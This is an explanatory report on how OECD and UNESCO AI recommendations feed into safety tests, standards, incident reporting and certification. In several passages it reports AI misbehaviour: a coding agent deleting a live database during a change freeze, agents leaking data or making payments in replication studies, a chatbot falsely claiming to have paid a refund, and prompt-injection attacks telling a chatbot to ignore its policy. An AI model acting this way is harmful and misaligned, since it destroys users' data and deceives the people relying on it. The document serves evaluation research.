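# How OECD and UNESCO recommendations shape AI safety tests and certification across countries

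## Recommendations, standards, test scenarios and certificates

An AI safety test is a way to find out what an artificial intelligence system can do and how it fails. Certification is a written assurance, normally from an independent body, that a system or the company behind it meets stated requirements. Governments increasingly want both. They also want tests that other countries can understand and perhaps accept, because companies build AI systems in one country and sell them in dozens.

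The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compare and coordinate their policies, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019. The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) adopted one on the ethics of AI in 2021. Both give states and companies general advice on how to handle AI, but neither is legally binding. National authorities, standards bodies and testing organisations decide what evaluators measure and what result is good enough.

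### Five kinds of document

Several documents usually connect a provision in a recommendation to a product's certificate. They differ in who issues them and how binding they are.

| Document | Who issues it | Does it bind? | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The member states of an international body | No, though it is a political commitment | Shared aims and vocabulary |
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority | Yes | Which systems fall under the rules, and who owes what duties |
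| Technical standard | A standards body | Not by itself | A common way to do, describe or measure something |
| Evaluation scenario | Whoever designs the test | Not by itself | What happens in the test and what counts as a pass |
| Certificate | An independent certification body | It is evidence, not a rule | That a particular product or provider met particular requirements |

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is not legally binding. The OECD Council could in principle have adopted a Decision instead, which binds every member that does not abstain. According to the legal note printed with the text, a Recommendation carries "an expectation that Adherents will do their best" to implement it. Adherents are the countries that have signed up, and they can come from outside the OECD. UNESCO (2021) likewise asks its member states to apply its text "on a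 voluntary basis", and mentions legislation among the steps they might take. All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. A principle from either text can therefore become a legal duty only after a legislature puts it into law.

The best-known such law is the European Union's AI Act. The OECD's director for science, technology and innovation described it as the first binding framework to regulate AI across the board instead of sector by sector (*Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit*, 2025). A law of this kind may require a product to be accurate or secure without specifying how to check, so technical standards provide the method.

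Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a technical regulation is mandatory, while a standard is a document from a recognised body "with which compliance is not mandatory". The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) reproduces these definitions in its *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022). HZN, Croatia's standards body, instead emphasises how a standard is made and used, defining it as a document that its makers reach by consensus and a recognised body approves, for common and repeated use. Both features matter for AI because consensus is slow, and a voluntary document can acquire legal force if policymakers refer to it in regulation, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out. In the EU, the European Commission can request a *harmonised standard*. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a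 company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, though a company can also prove compliance in other ways.

Two pairs of organisations write most of the standards that matter here. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies made up of national delegations, and they run a joint subcommittee on AI called JTC 1/SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards meant to support the AI Act. Each delegation in the ISO/IEC system has an equal vote. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* treats this broad participation as a source of legitimacy, but notes that standards are typically revised every five years, though a committee can start sooner, and that most of the finished texts are behind a paywall. The paper also found in 2024 that standards bodies had concentrated on terminology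 and were only starting on management processes, and that more work was needed on standards for measuring and testing products, which could specify the details of a safety test.

The word "standard" can be confusing because people also use it for texts that are not technical standards. The OECD presents its Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and UNESCO New Zealand calls the UNESCO text the first global standard on AI ethics. In both phrases the word means a norm for governments, and no technical standards body wrote either text.

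*Conformity assessment* is the general term for showing that a product, process or organisation meets the requirements that apply to it. Depending on the rules, the provider may do this itself or may have to use an outside assessor. Testing is one part of the process and determines a characteristic of the thing under test, such as an error rate. Certification comes afterwards, when an independent body gives what ISO's *Conformity assessment* calls "written assurance (a certificate)" that the thing meets specific requirements. Each requirement that must hold before the body issues the certificate is a *certification criterion*. The formal definition in IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from a former international forum of accreditation bodies, allows for certificates of "products, processes, systems or persons". A certificate may therefore cover a company's management procedures without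 showing how any one of its AI systems behaves.

Separate certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates behind the phrase "ISO certified". Accreditation bodies check that certifiers and laboratories are competent and impartial. An organisation called Global Accreditation Cooperation now oversees the accreditation bodies internationally.

### The seven parts of a test

Of these documents, only the evaluation scenario describes an actual test in full. Evaluators use several names for roughly the same thing. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government testing offices, uses "evaluation protocol" for the full set of procedures in an evaluation, including the choice of test items, the wording of prompts and the scoring of outputs. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) catalogues the elements found in many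 existing evaluations and notes that no single evaluation need contain all of them. Knowing seven parts is enough to follow an argument about whether two tests are the same.

One example is a chatbot that handles refunds for an online shop. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) also uses this example. The figures below are invented.

| Part | In the refund test |
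|---|---|
| System | The chatbot as customers meet it: a language model, the shop's policy documents, content filters and a tool that pays out refunds |
| Task | Handle refund requests under a policy that allows returns within 30 days |
| Environment | A copy of the order database, with the refund tool connected to a dummy payment account |
| User or attacker | 150 honest customers, and 50 who lie about dates or paste in text telling the chatbot to ignore its policy |
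| Elicitation effort | Ten attempts for each dishonest customer, who may reword the request each time |
| Scoring rule | A program checks the dummy account for refunds outside the policy, and a person reads the replies for invented rules |
| Pass mark | No improper refunds at all, and no more wrong answers than the shop's human staff give |

Changing any row makes it a different test. If the evaluator removes the policy documents and the refund tool and questions only the language model, the test covers a different system and reveals different kinds of failure. As the Singapore institute explains, a general-purpose model might make up a fact about history, whereas a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy that the company never had. A chatbot that can move money can also pay the wrong refund, or tell the customer that it has paid one when it has not.

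*Elicitation*, the least familiar part, is the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, to bring out what a system can do. Suppose a dishonest customer has a 5% chance of extracting an improper refund in any one conversation. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Two evaluators could honestly report 5% and 40% for the same chatbot and customer. NAAIMES tells evaluators to document how many trials they ran and how they combined them, because the method of combining changes what the test measures.

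The pass mark differs from the other six decisions because it depends on how much failure somebody is willing to accept. Singapore AISI acknowledges that no universal threshold exists for AI systems and suggests two ways to set a pass mark, both of which appear in the refund example. An evaluator can name failures that are unacceptable however rare they are and however well the system does otherwise, or can compare the system with something familiar, such as an earlier version, a similar product or a human doing the same job. The comparison still requires someone to judge what is tolerable, such as the human error rate.

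### Testing a model and certifying a product

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Companies build many different products on each one. The public bodies that test frontier models are mostly *national institutes*, which are government AI safety or security institutes, or offices that do the same job. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Other countries, including Canada, France and Singapore, have their own.

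Most of these institutes have no power to certify or ban products. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. The American centre also drafts testing practices, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* offers for "voluntary adoption". The institutes typically produce findings about what a model can do and leave it to others to act on them.

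Nine countries and the European Union coordinate this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the countries as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya and Singapore are not OECD members, and China is not in the Network. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where Britain also took over as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a shift towards rigorous and comparable ways of measuring AI's capabilities and risks.

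The Network finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers automated evaluations of language models, in which software, often another language model, scores each answer without human judgment. It refers readers to other documents for tests of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), and it leaves out adversarial attacks on a model's safeguards and the interpretation of results. Leaving out interpretation makes sense for institutes whose job is to measure, but an evaluator could follow the guidance exactly and still have no basis for saying that a model had passed.

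A certifier has to say exactly that. It also usually assesses something different: a finished product for a particular use, often one that the law treats as *high-risk AI*, meaning AI that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights and whose provider therefore has extra duties. Jurisdictions differ on which uses they list as high-risk. Someone assessing a tool that ranks job applicants needs to know whether it treats applicants fairly and whether its maker keeps proper records. An institute examining the underlying language model may want to know whether it can help someone break into computer networks, and neither assessment can replace the other. Singapore AISI makes part of this point when it warns that a strong score on public leaderboards does not show that a model, or a system built on it, is fit for deployment.

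The division between measurement and regulation is not complete, and the EU's AI Office is involved in both. Its safety unit takes part in the Network's work, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* described the Office in 2024 as resembling a safety institute while also overseeing the standards that CEN and CENELEC were writing for the AI Act. Private evaluators can also be involved in both, since the Network wrote its guidance for outside testers who may work for governments or businesses.

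### Same rules, compatible rules, accepted results

When governments talk about aligning their approaches to AI, they may mean any of three things. *Harmonisation* means countries adopt identical rules. *Interoperability* means their rules differ but are compatible, so a company can satisfy both sets and reuse much of the same evidence. *Mutual recognition* means one country accepts another's test results or certificates without repeating the work.

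A country can have one of these without the others. Two governments could set the same limit on improper refunds but each insist on running its own test, so the shop would have to pay for two tests. They could also keep different limits but trust each other's laboratories, so a laboratory in the first country would test the chatbot against the second country's limit, and the second country would accept the report.

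In his March 2025 speech, Sheehan told an audience of standards specialists that the OECD wanted legal frameworks compatible enough for AI systems to operate across borders, but that its objective was "not to achieve full harmonization" of AI regulation. He explained that member countries have different histories, economic priorities and levels of AI use, and already set different policies on taxation and education. He said technical standards can bring legal systems closer only if the people writing them start from shared principles and agree on the meaning of basic terms, such as "AI system" and "AI incident". Otherwise, he warned, standardisation could entrench the differences between countries.

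## What the OECD texts ask of AI evaluation

The OECD's Recommendation on AI contains five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI systems, and five recommendations for governments. The text that the OECD Council adopted mentions testing only twice, once in a list of the phases of an AI system's life and once in a suggestion that governments consider controlled environments for trying systems out. The Recommendation gives evaluators a list of outcomes to look for.

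Most of those outcomes are in principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. A system should work appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk under "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". Under principle 1.5, on accountability, whoever is responsible for a system should keep track of its datasets, processes and decisions so that somebody can later analyse its outputs, and should manage its risks systematically in every phase of its life cycle.

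These principles could organize a test of the refund chatbot described earlier. Honest customers would represent normal use, customers who lie about dates would represent foreseeable misuse, and an order database that crashes mid-conversation would be an adverse condition. To test accountability, the evaluator could pick ten refunds and ask the shop to reconstruct why the chatbot issued each one.

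OECD ministers revised the Recommendation in May 2024, partly because of generative AI. They added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. They also extended the text to cover deliberate and accidental uses outside a system's intended purpose, and moved the passages on traceability and risk management into the accountability principle. The override clause probably matters most to evaluators, because they cannot check it by reading a chatbot's answers. For example, they would have to press the stop button while a chatbot is paying refunds and see whether the pending payments also stop.

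The Recommendation does not describe a test method, set a pass mark or name a body to run tests. Instead of a pass mark, principle 1.4 uses the words "appropriately" and "unreasonable". One evaluator might decide that a single improper refund in 500 attempts is unreasonable, another might accept ten, and both could cite the principle. The omission looks deliberate, because the OECD wanted a text flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field. It asks governments to promote global technical standards, where it expects the detail to go.

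In 2024 the OECD reviewed the Recommendation and concluded that it had become a significant reference for national AI policymaking. The OECD was judging its own work. An outsider can check the Recommendation's influence on vocabulary more easily than its influence on policy, because checking vocabulary only requires comparing two texts.

### Shared definitions

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect physical or virtual environments. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after release. The OECD Council adopted this wording in November 2023, adding "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI.

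The EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) all adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system, refer to it or depart from it only slightly, according to the glossary that the OECD published with its later guidance for companies. The convention, a human rights treaty open to countries outside Europe, repeats the OECD's wording almost exactly. EU legislators moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the core of the definition. NIST published its framework in January 2023, before the OECD updated its definition, so it adapted the older wording, which did not mention content as an output.

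A shared definition settles whether a product is in scope, so a company that sells in several countries can keep one inventory of its AI systems instead of arguing the point in each. But the definition doesn't cover how to test those systems, and agreement on the main term can hide disagreement on related terms such as "deploy". A note to the OECD's guidance uses "deploy" to mean making a system available, whereas a "deployer" in the EU AI Act is an organisation or person using a system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. If a software company sells the refund chatbot to a shop, the software company deploys it in the OECD's sense, but the shop is the deployer in EU law, so two contracts that both require "testing by the deployer" could assign the work to different firms.

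The definition of "risk" also varies. The EU AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. NIST follows ISO in including good outcomes as well as bad ones. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies define it as the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society, including harm linked to a company only through its suppliers or customers. A risk score from one framework may therefore mean little in another.

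The OECD's second source of vocabulary is its 2022 Framework for the Classification of AI Systems. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) summarises it as 37 criteria under five headings: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. A policymaker could use it to describe the refund chatbot as a customer-service system that affects consumers, generates content and acts with some autonomy. NIST adapted the headings for the AI lifecycle diagram in its risk framework, but had to add more about testing, which it placed throughout the lifecycle. This is one of the few cases where an OECD text has visibly influenced a document that evaluators use.

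### From incident report to test scenario

The OECD's work on incidents comes closer to a test, because an incident report describes a particular system failing in a particular way. Under the OECD's May 2024 definition, an *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. For example, it is an incident if a chatbot pays false refunds. An evaluator's finding before launch that the chatbot could do this might count as a hazard.

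Perset and her co-authors turned these definitions into a form that governments can use to collect comparable reports. They gathered 88 possible fields from four sources, including the classification framework and the public AI Incident Database. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others. Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

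A case in the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article introducing the form, shows how much such a report would help a test designer. A man who lived in Atlanta spent ten days in jail after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a handbag theft in Louisiana. Investigators cleared him when they noticed a small mole on the real suspect's face. The table compares the fields of the OECD form with the seven parts of a test.

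| Part of the test | What the OECD form collects | What the designer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| System | Product name and version (optional) | The match threshold and the photo database |
| Task | A broad category, such as recognition (optional) | The exact comparison the police ran |
| Environment | Industry and business function (optional) | Image quality, lighting and camera angle |
| User or attacker | Whether misuse, overreliance or human error played a part (mandatory) | What officers did with the match |
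| Elicitation effort | Steps to reproduce the incident (optional) | How many searches to run, and with which images |
| Scoring rule | Type and severity of harm (mandatory) | What counts as a false match |
| Pass mark | Nothing | A tolerable rate of false matches |

The mandatory fields mostly record what went wrong and how badly, which is useful to policymakers, but testers need the optional fields. Perset and colleagues designed the form for monitoring and acknowledge that some regulators may want to ask people with privileged access for more information, such as causes. They also encourage authorities to make more fields mandatory where that suits them, so a regulator interested in testing could require the steps to reproduce an incident while still using the common format.

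The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds cases in news reports and uses language models to sort them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The AI Incident Database, where human editors review submissions, held 1,460 incidents. The two collections define an incident slightly differently, so their incident counts are not directly comparable.

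Researchers have begun to turn incidents into tests. The most developed attempt is by Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, who studied AI agents that had deleted files, leaked data or made payments. They treat each report as a claim about cause, and rebuild the scene twice. One copy contains the hazard that the report blames, while the other is the same except that the hazard is missing. They run a model many times in each copy, and a program inspects the final state to decide whether harm occurred. The effect of the hazard on a model *M* is the difference between two probabilities:

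τ_M = Pr[harm | hazard present] − Pr[harm | hazard removed]

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. In the reconstruction, the agent has to fix a bug, and running the software's tests wipes the live data. In the control copy, the tests use a temporary database. Current models destroyed the live data in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions, which puts τ at roughly 0.5. The control matters because an agent may cause damage for a reason unrelated to the hazard, and a single rerun could not rule that out.

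The team built 108 replications covering 96 of the 253 incidents, and the reported harm occurred in 89% of the replications. Agents built on five current models repeated the mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. This is good evidence that the blamed hazards can cause the harm, but weaker evidence of what happened in the original incidents, because the researchers could not see the companies' logs and filled gaps in the reports with neutral assumptions.

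Wang and colleagues' checks of the reports are also relevant to the OECD's monitor, which relies on the news. They compared each of the 253 records with the most detailed source they could find and had to correct 76. Two conflicted with their sources. In one, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. A tester who built a scenario from the headline alone would have tested for an AI failure that had not occurred.

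Incidents can also show what existing tests miss. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events and compares them with the 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark. Every InjecAgent case involves prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which harmed someone. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that 62 of their 72 incidents with real-world harm had no attacker. The two teams used some of the same public reports, including the Replit case, so their findings are not independent. But a test suite made only of attacks leaves out a large class of known failures.

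Kumar and colleagues use their records as starting points for new test scenarios. Their employer sells agent-security products, which gives them an interest in finding gaps in other people's tests. But they acknowledge that public reports reflect who chooses to publish and that successful safeguards rarely make the news, so a catalogue of them can suggest what to test for but cannot show how often a failure happens.

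Neither team built its tests from the OECD's categories. Wang and colleagues searched the web themselves and labelled incidents their own way. Kumar and colleagues created a new registry partly because the OECD's monitor, like other general collections, does not require details such as which tools an agent could use or what triggered the failure. The OECD's categories might help a regulator decide which kinds of harm to test for, but on this evidence the tests themselves have to be based on more detailed records.

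A third project starts from ordinary use instead of failure. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, asked financial services specialists to describe how their organisations use AI. The specialists filled in a worksheet on the purpose, sector, users, intended outcomes, possible impacts and measures of success. A language model then expanded their answers in three stages, with people reviewing the results each time, into 107 scenarios on subjects such as reporting suspicious transactions and writing credit memos. The rubric for judging the finished scenarios draws on the OECD AI Principles, among other sources, so the principles can serve as a checklist for whether a scenario covers the right concerns.

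### The 2026 guidance for companies

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026, according to G&Institute's *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD*. Due diligence here means a company's process for identifying and addressing harm it might be involved in. The guidance applies the OECD's long-standing guidelines for multinational companies to AI and covers testing in much more detail than the Recommendation does.

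The OECD's due diligence guidance for AI covers companies that supply money, data, hardware or other inputs, companies that develop and operate AI systems, and companies that use them. It also covers firms that test and validate models or develop metrics, so an evaluation company has to do its own due diligence. All these companies follow the same six steps, which the OECD illustrates with practical examples.

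| Step | What the company does | Where testing comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts responsible conduct into its policies and management | It sets its own thresholds for tolerable risk |
| 2 | Identifies and assesses harm | It reviews test and validation evidence |
| 3 | Stops, prevents or reduces harm | It attacks its own system to find weaknesses, and tests thoroughly before restoring a suspended one |
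| 4 | Tracks whether its measures work | It documents test sets, metrics and tools |
| 5 | Communicates what it has done | It publishes details of evaluations |
| 6 | Helps to put right harm that it caused or contributed to | An independent panel may audit the system |

The most useful passage for an evaluator is in Step 2.2, on assessing the most serious risks in depth. The OECD suggests that companies developing or operating AI review their "TEVV information" (test and evaluation, verification and validation). The review should cover how the tests were designed, how the data were chosen and whether the data are accurate and representative. It should also cover *construct validation*, or checking that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, if an evaluator scores the refund chatbot on politeness, the score may be reliable without measuring improper refunds.

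The OECD adds that the tools used to measure risk should themselves be tested and proven useful. For example, a company that uses a language model to score answers would need evidence that the model agrees with competent human judges before relying on its scores. Step 4 applies the same thinking to systems already in use. Companies should track performance under conditions similar to actual use, and record the test sets and metrics so that a later decline is visible.

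Even this guidance lets each company decide what counts as passing. It sets no accuracy threshold or minimum number of trials, and it has no list of required tests. The OECD describes its examples as non-exhaustive and not suitable for every situation. It also expects effort to depend on a company's size and on how severe the harm could be. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan should check for harm more thoroughly than a small shop with a chatbot, but it is up to the bank to justify how much more thoroughly.

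The guidance is voluntary, but ignoring it can have consequences. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinationals maintain National Contact Points, offices that hear complaints about companies from any person or organisation. These offices offer mediation, may make recommendations and must publish a final statement. The OECD expects them to find the AI guidance useful when they assess complaints, so a company that ignored alarming test results might have to explain itself to a Contact Point, though it would not face a fine there or lose a certificate.

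### One row of the crosswalk

The OECD begins each step with a *crosswalk*, a table of related provisions in other laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. The entries for Step 4, on tracking results, include these five.

| Framework | Provisions the OECD lists under Step 4 | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Article 9(5)–(8) on testing, Article 55(1)(c) on incident reporting, Article 60 on tests in real-world conditions, Article 72 on monitoring after sale | Law |
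| Korea's AI Basic Act | Articles 32 and 34 | Law |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Items in parts 4 (safety), 5 (security) and 6 (robustness) | Voluntary testing framework |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Measure 1 and 4 | Voluntary guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Clauses 8.1, 9 and 10, with annex items on monitoring, logging and incident communication | Standard for a company's management system |

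The EU row would save some searching for a company that makes a tool for ranking job applicants, has tested it on past applications, recorded error rates for men and women, and kept the test set and software. The row lists four articles. Article 9 concerns the testing the company has already done, and its test file may well be useful evidence under that article. Article 60 would matter if the company wanted to try the tool on real applicants before release, and Article 72 would matter afterwards. Article 55 concerns general-purpose models, so it is probably irrelevant unless the company also makes the underlying model. The row does not specify which error rate would be acceptable under EU law, what form the evidence should take or who has to check it.

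Another row covers ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The same file might help to show an auditor that the company monitors its products and acts on problems, even if the results were poor, provided that the company had noticed and responded. In the row for Singapore's framework, the OECD points to items on safety, security and robustness but to none on fairness, so a company following only this row would not learn where its comparison of men and women belongs. The pointers are also broad. The OECD gives exactly the same Singaporean items for Step 3, on reducing harm, as for Step 4.

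The OECD warns that the table "is not an equivalency framework", because the other texts differ in the scope and nature of what they expect. Two entries in the table cover related subjects, but meeting one does not mean meeting the other. The OECD also cautions companies against treating its guidance as a "blueprint for compliance". It says that complying with other frameworks will often count towards following its guidance, but does not promise that following its guidance will count towards complying with them.

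Of the three kinds of alignment that governments talk about, the crosswalk therefore helps with interoperability but not with mutual recognition.

### Criticism of the guidance

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had lobbied on the OECD's guidance for two years, was disappointed by it. Its main objection is that the guidance does not set out the wide range of harms that AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, with examples of each. It also objects that the guidance does not single out governments as users, and potential abusers, of AI under repressive regimes, and only implies that other AI laws and standards are weak on involving and compensating affected people. The network still recommends the guidance to campaigners because it applies all six due diligence steps to AI and covers matters that many parallel rules leave out.

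The OECD has a partial answer to each complaint. It says it chose a "risk-agnostic approach" so that the text would not go out of date, and it does give examples, including software that helps decide prison sentences, data centres that drain local water supplies, and a firm that uses AI surveillance against workers organising a union. The guidance includes advice on working in countries whose laws conflict with international standards, including a warning against using AI to repress peaceful protest. The OECD also says in the introduction that other frameworks deal less fully with stakeholder engagement and remediation, though it does not say which frameworks fall short or where.

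OECD Watch's main complaint is a strong one for evaluation, because a tester cannot test for harm in general and has to begin with a particular harm to a particular group of people. General steps age better than lists of harms, but a company that wants to do little can follow a risk-agnostic text and choose to examine risks it finds comfortable. The requirement to consult affected people offers some protection, if the company takes it seriously. The OECD also plans to publish worked cases online for specific risks and types of company. OECD Watch welcomes this plan, and the cases could come much closer to usable test scenarios.

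### What companies disclose under the Hiroshima Process

The OECD also runs a scheme through which companies publish accounts of their own practices. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large advanced economies began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and governments then wanted a way to see whether companies were following it. The OECD developed a questionnaire with companies, academics and civil society, tested it with 20 organisations in ten countries, and launched it on 7 February 2025 (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*; CADE, *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*).

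Participation has grown slowly. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced 19 reports in the first round. By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had published one, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group that takes part in the process. The OECD released version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 2 June 2026 and gave organisations until 1 September to submit reports for the next analysis (OECD, 2026). The early participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the scheme reaches several of the companies whose models matter most, but 25 is a tiny share of the organisations that develop or sell AI.

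According to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, the OECD's 2025 analysis of the first reports found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risk, including AI-based tools and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail). The finding relies on what organisations chose to report about themselves, and those that volunteered are probably among the more careful ones.

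A common questionnaire makes it easier to compare how companies describe their practices, but not how safe their systems are. Two developers may both report adversarial testing before release, even if one gave three employees an afternoon to do it and the other hired outside specialists for two months. Without the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the results, a reader cannot tell which model is harder to misuse. The participants also range from universities, advisory firms and telecommunications companies to large AI developers, and a good answer from a university would look quite different from one from Google.

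The OECD says on the reporting site that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks or equivalence to them. CADE notes that listing an organisation neither endorses nor certifies it. A regulator might still use the reports as a starting point for questions, particularly if a company's published account of its testing differed from what it said in a licence application or sales contract.

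The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, introduced in June 2025, measure AI more broadly. They compare the best available AI with human abilities on nine five-level scales, covering areas such as language, problem solving, vision and handling objects. The first edition placed AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale, but it reflected the systems of late 2024 and is now badly out of date. The indicators are meant to help governments plan for changes in education and work. Because they rate the technology as a whole, the shop could not use a high level on the language scale to judge whether its chatbot could keep to a refund policy.

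## What the UNESCO texts ask of AI evaluation

UNESCO's member states adopted their text on AI on 23 November 2021, two and a half years after the OECD adopted its own. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has 141 numbered paragraphs. It begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just societies. It then sets out ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and human oversight, and gives governments advice in eleven policy areas, from health to culture. UNESCO chose not to define AI precisely, because any definition would have to change with the technology. Its loose description covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". The OECD's definition is more useful for deciding whether a product is in scope.

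UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation unanimously, according to UNESCO (2024). They included China, which is outside both the OECD and the International Network. The United States was not a member at the time, having left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in July 2023, but in July 2025 the State Department announced that it would leave again on 31 December 2026. Leaving will not change American companies' legal duties, because the Recommendation is not binding. But the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based, will have no vote if the members revise the text after it leaves.

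### Deciding whether to use AI at all

UNESCO's principle of proportionality applies when somebody chooses an AI method, before most safety tests start. Whoever chooses the method should be able to justify it on three grounds. It should suit a legitimate aim and go no further than the aim requires, it should not violate human rights, and it should fit its context and have a rigorous scientific basis. A facial recognition system that takes school attendance might never misidentify a pupil and still fail on the first ground, because a teacher can call the register without scanning anybody's face.

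The same principle includes "do no harm". If an AI system could harm people, communities or the environment, those responsible should assess the risk and take steps to prevent the harm. UNESCO wants a human to make the final decision when the effects are hard to reverse or lives are at stake. It also says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but it defines neither term, so two countries could both ban social scoring in law and mean different things by it. UNESCO's later guidance says that the Recommendation "prohibits" these uses, which overstates the force of a voluntary text.

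### What the Recommendation says about tests and certificates

UNESCO's text says more about testing than the OECD's does. Five paragraphs matter most.

| Paragraph | What UNESCO recommends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Those who build or use AI should test systems that may threaten human rights before release, in real-world conditions if needed | Which tests to run |
| 53 | Governments should set out a procedure for ethical impact assessments, including external review | Who the reviewers are |
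| 56 | Countries should consider certifying AI systems and recognising one another's certificates | What a system must do to earn a certificate |
| 57 | Public authorities should assess their own AI systems, and governments should prohibit uses that would violate human rights law | Who checks the assessment |
| 64 | Governments and international bodies should write standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency" | The levels |

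Paragraph 56 proposed mutual recognition of AI certification three years before the International Network began. UNESCO suggests that certification should be more thorough for sensitive uses and those that could have a greater effect on human rights or the environment. Auditors might examine the system, its data or the provider's procedures. Certifiers should keep monitoring the system and recertify it if necessary, without creating too much paperwork for small companies. The paragraph only encourages countries to consider these measures.

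In paragraph 64, UNESCO comes close to asking for common pass marks but leaves others to set them. The measurable levels are meant to let assessors judge systems objectively and determine how far each one complies.

Under another passage, a company from a country with ethical standards for AI should follow them when it exports to a country that has none. If a firm has to check its hiring tool for bias at home, it should presumably do the same before selling the tool abroad. This would spread one country's tests to others without an agreement between governments, although UNESCO cannot make the firm comply.

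In September 2026, nearly five years after UNESCO adopted the principles, its deputy director-general, Asa Regner, told a forum in Riyadh that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI and that delegates would explore how to put the principles into practice. The head of Saudi Arabia's AI authority said there that countries should share principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and cultures, according to *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (杨, 2026).

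### The Ethical Impact Assessment

The *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a long questionnaire, is UNESCO's tool for examining a particular AI system. It is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, because government purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms reach sensitive public services. Companies that develop AI can also use it.

Buyers often know too little about a system to answer every question. UNESCO therefore suggests they start with what they know, such as the purpose of the project, and send most of the technical questions to the companies bidding for the work. They can use the replies to help choose a supplier and can write requirements into the contract. The contract may be the most practical way to turn UNESCO's voluntary text into a binding duty, because a supplier that has agreed to test its system for bias must do so even if no law requires it.

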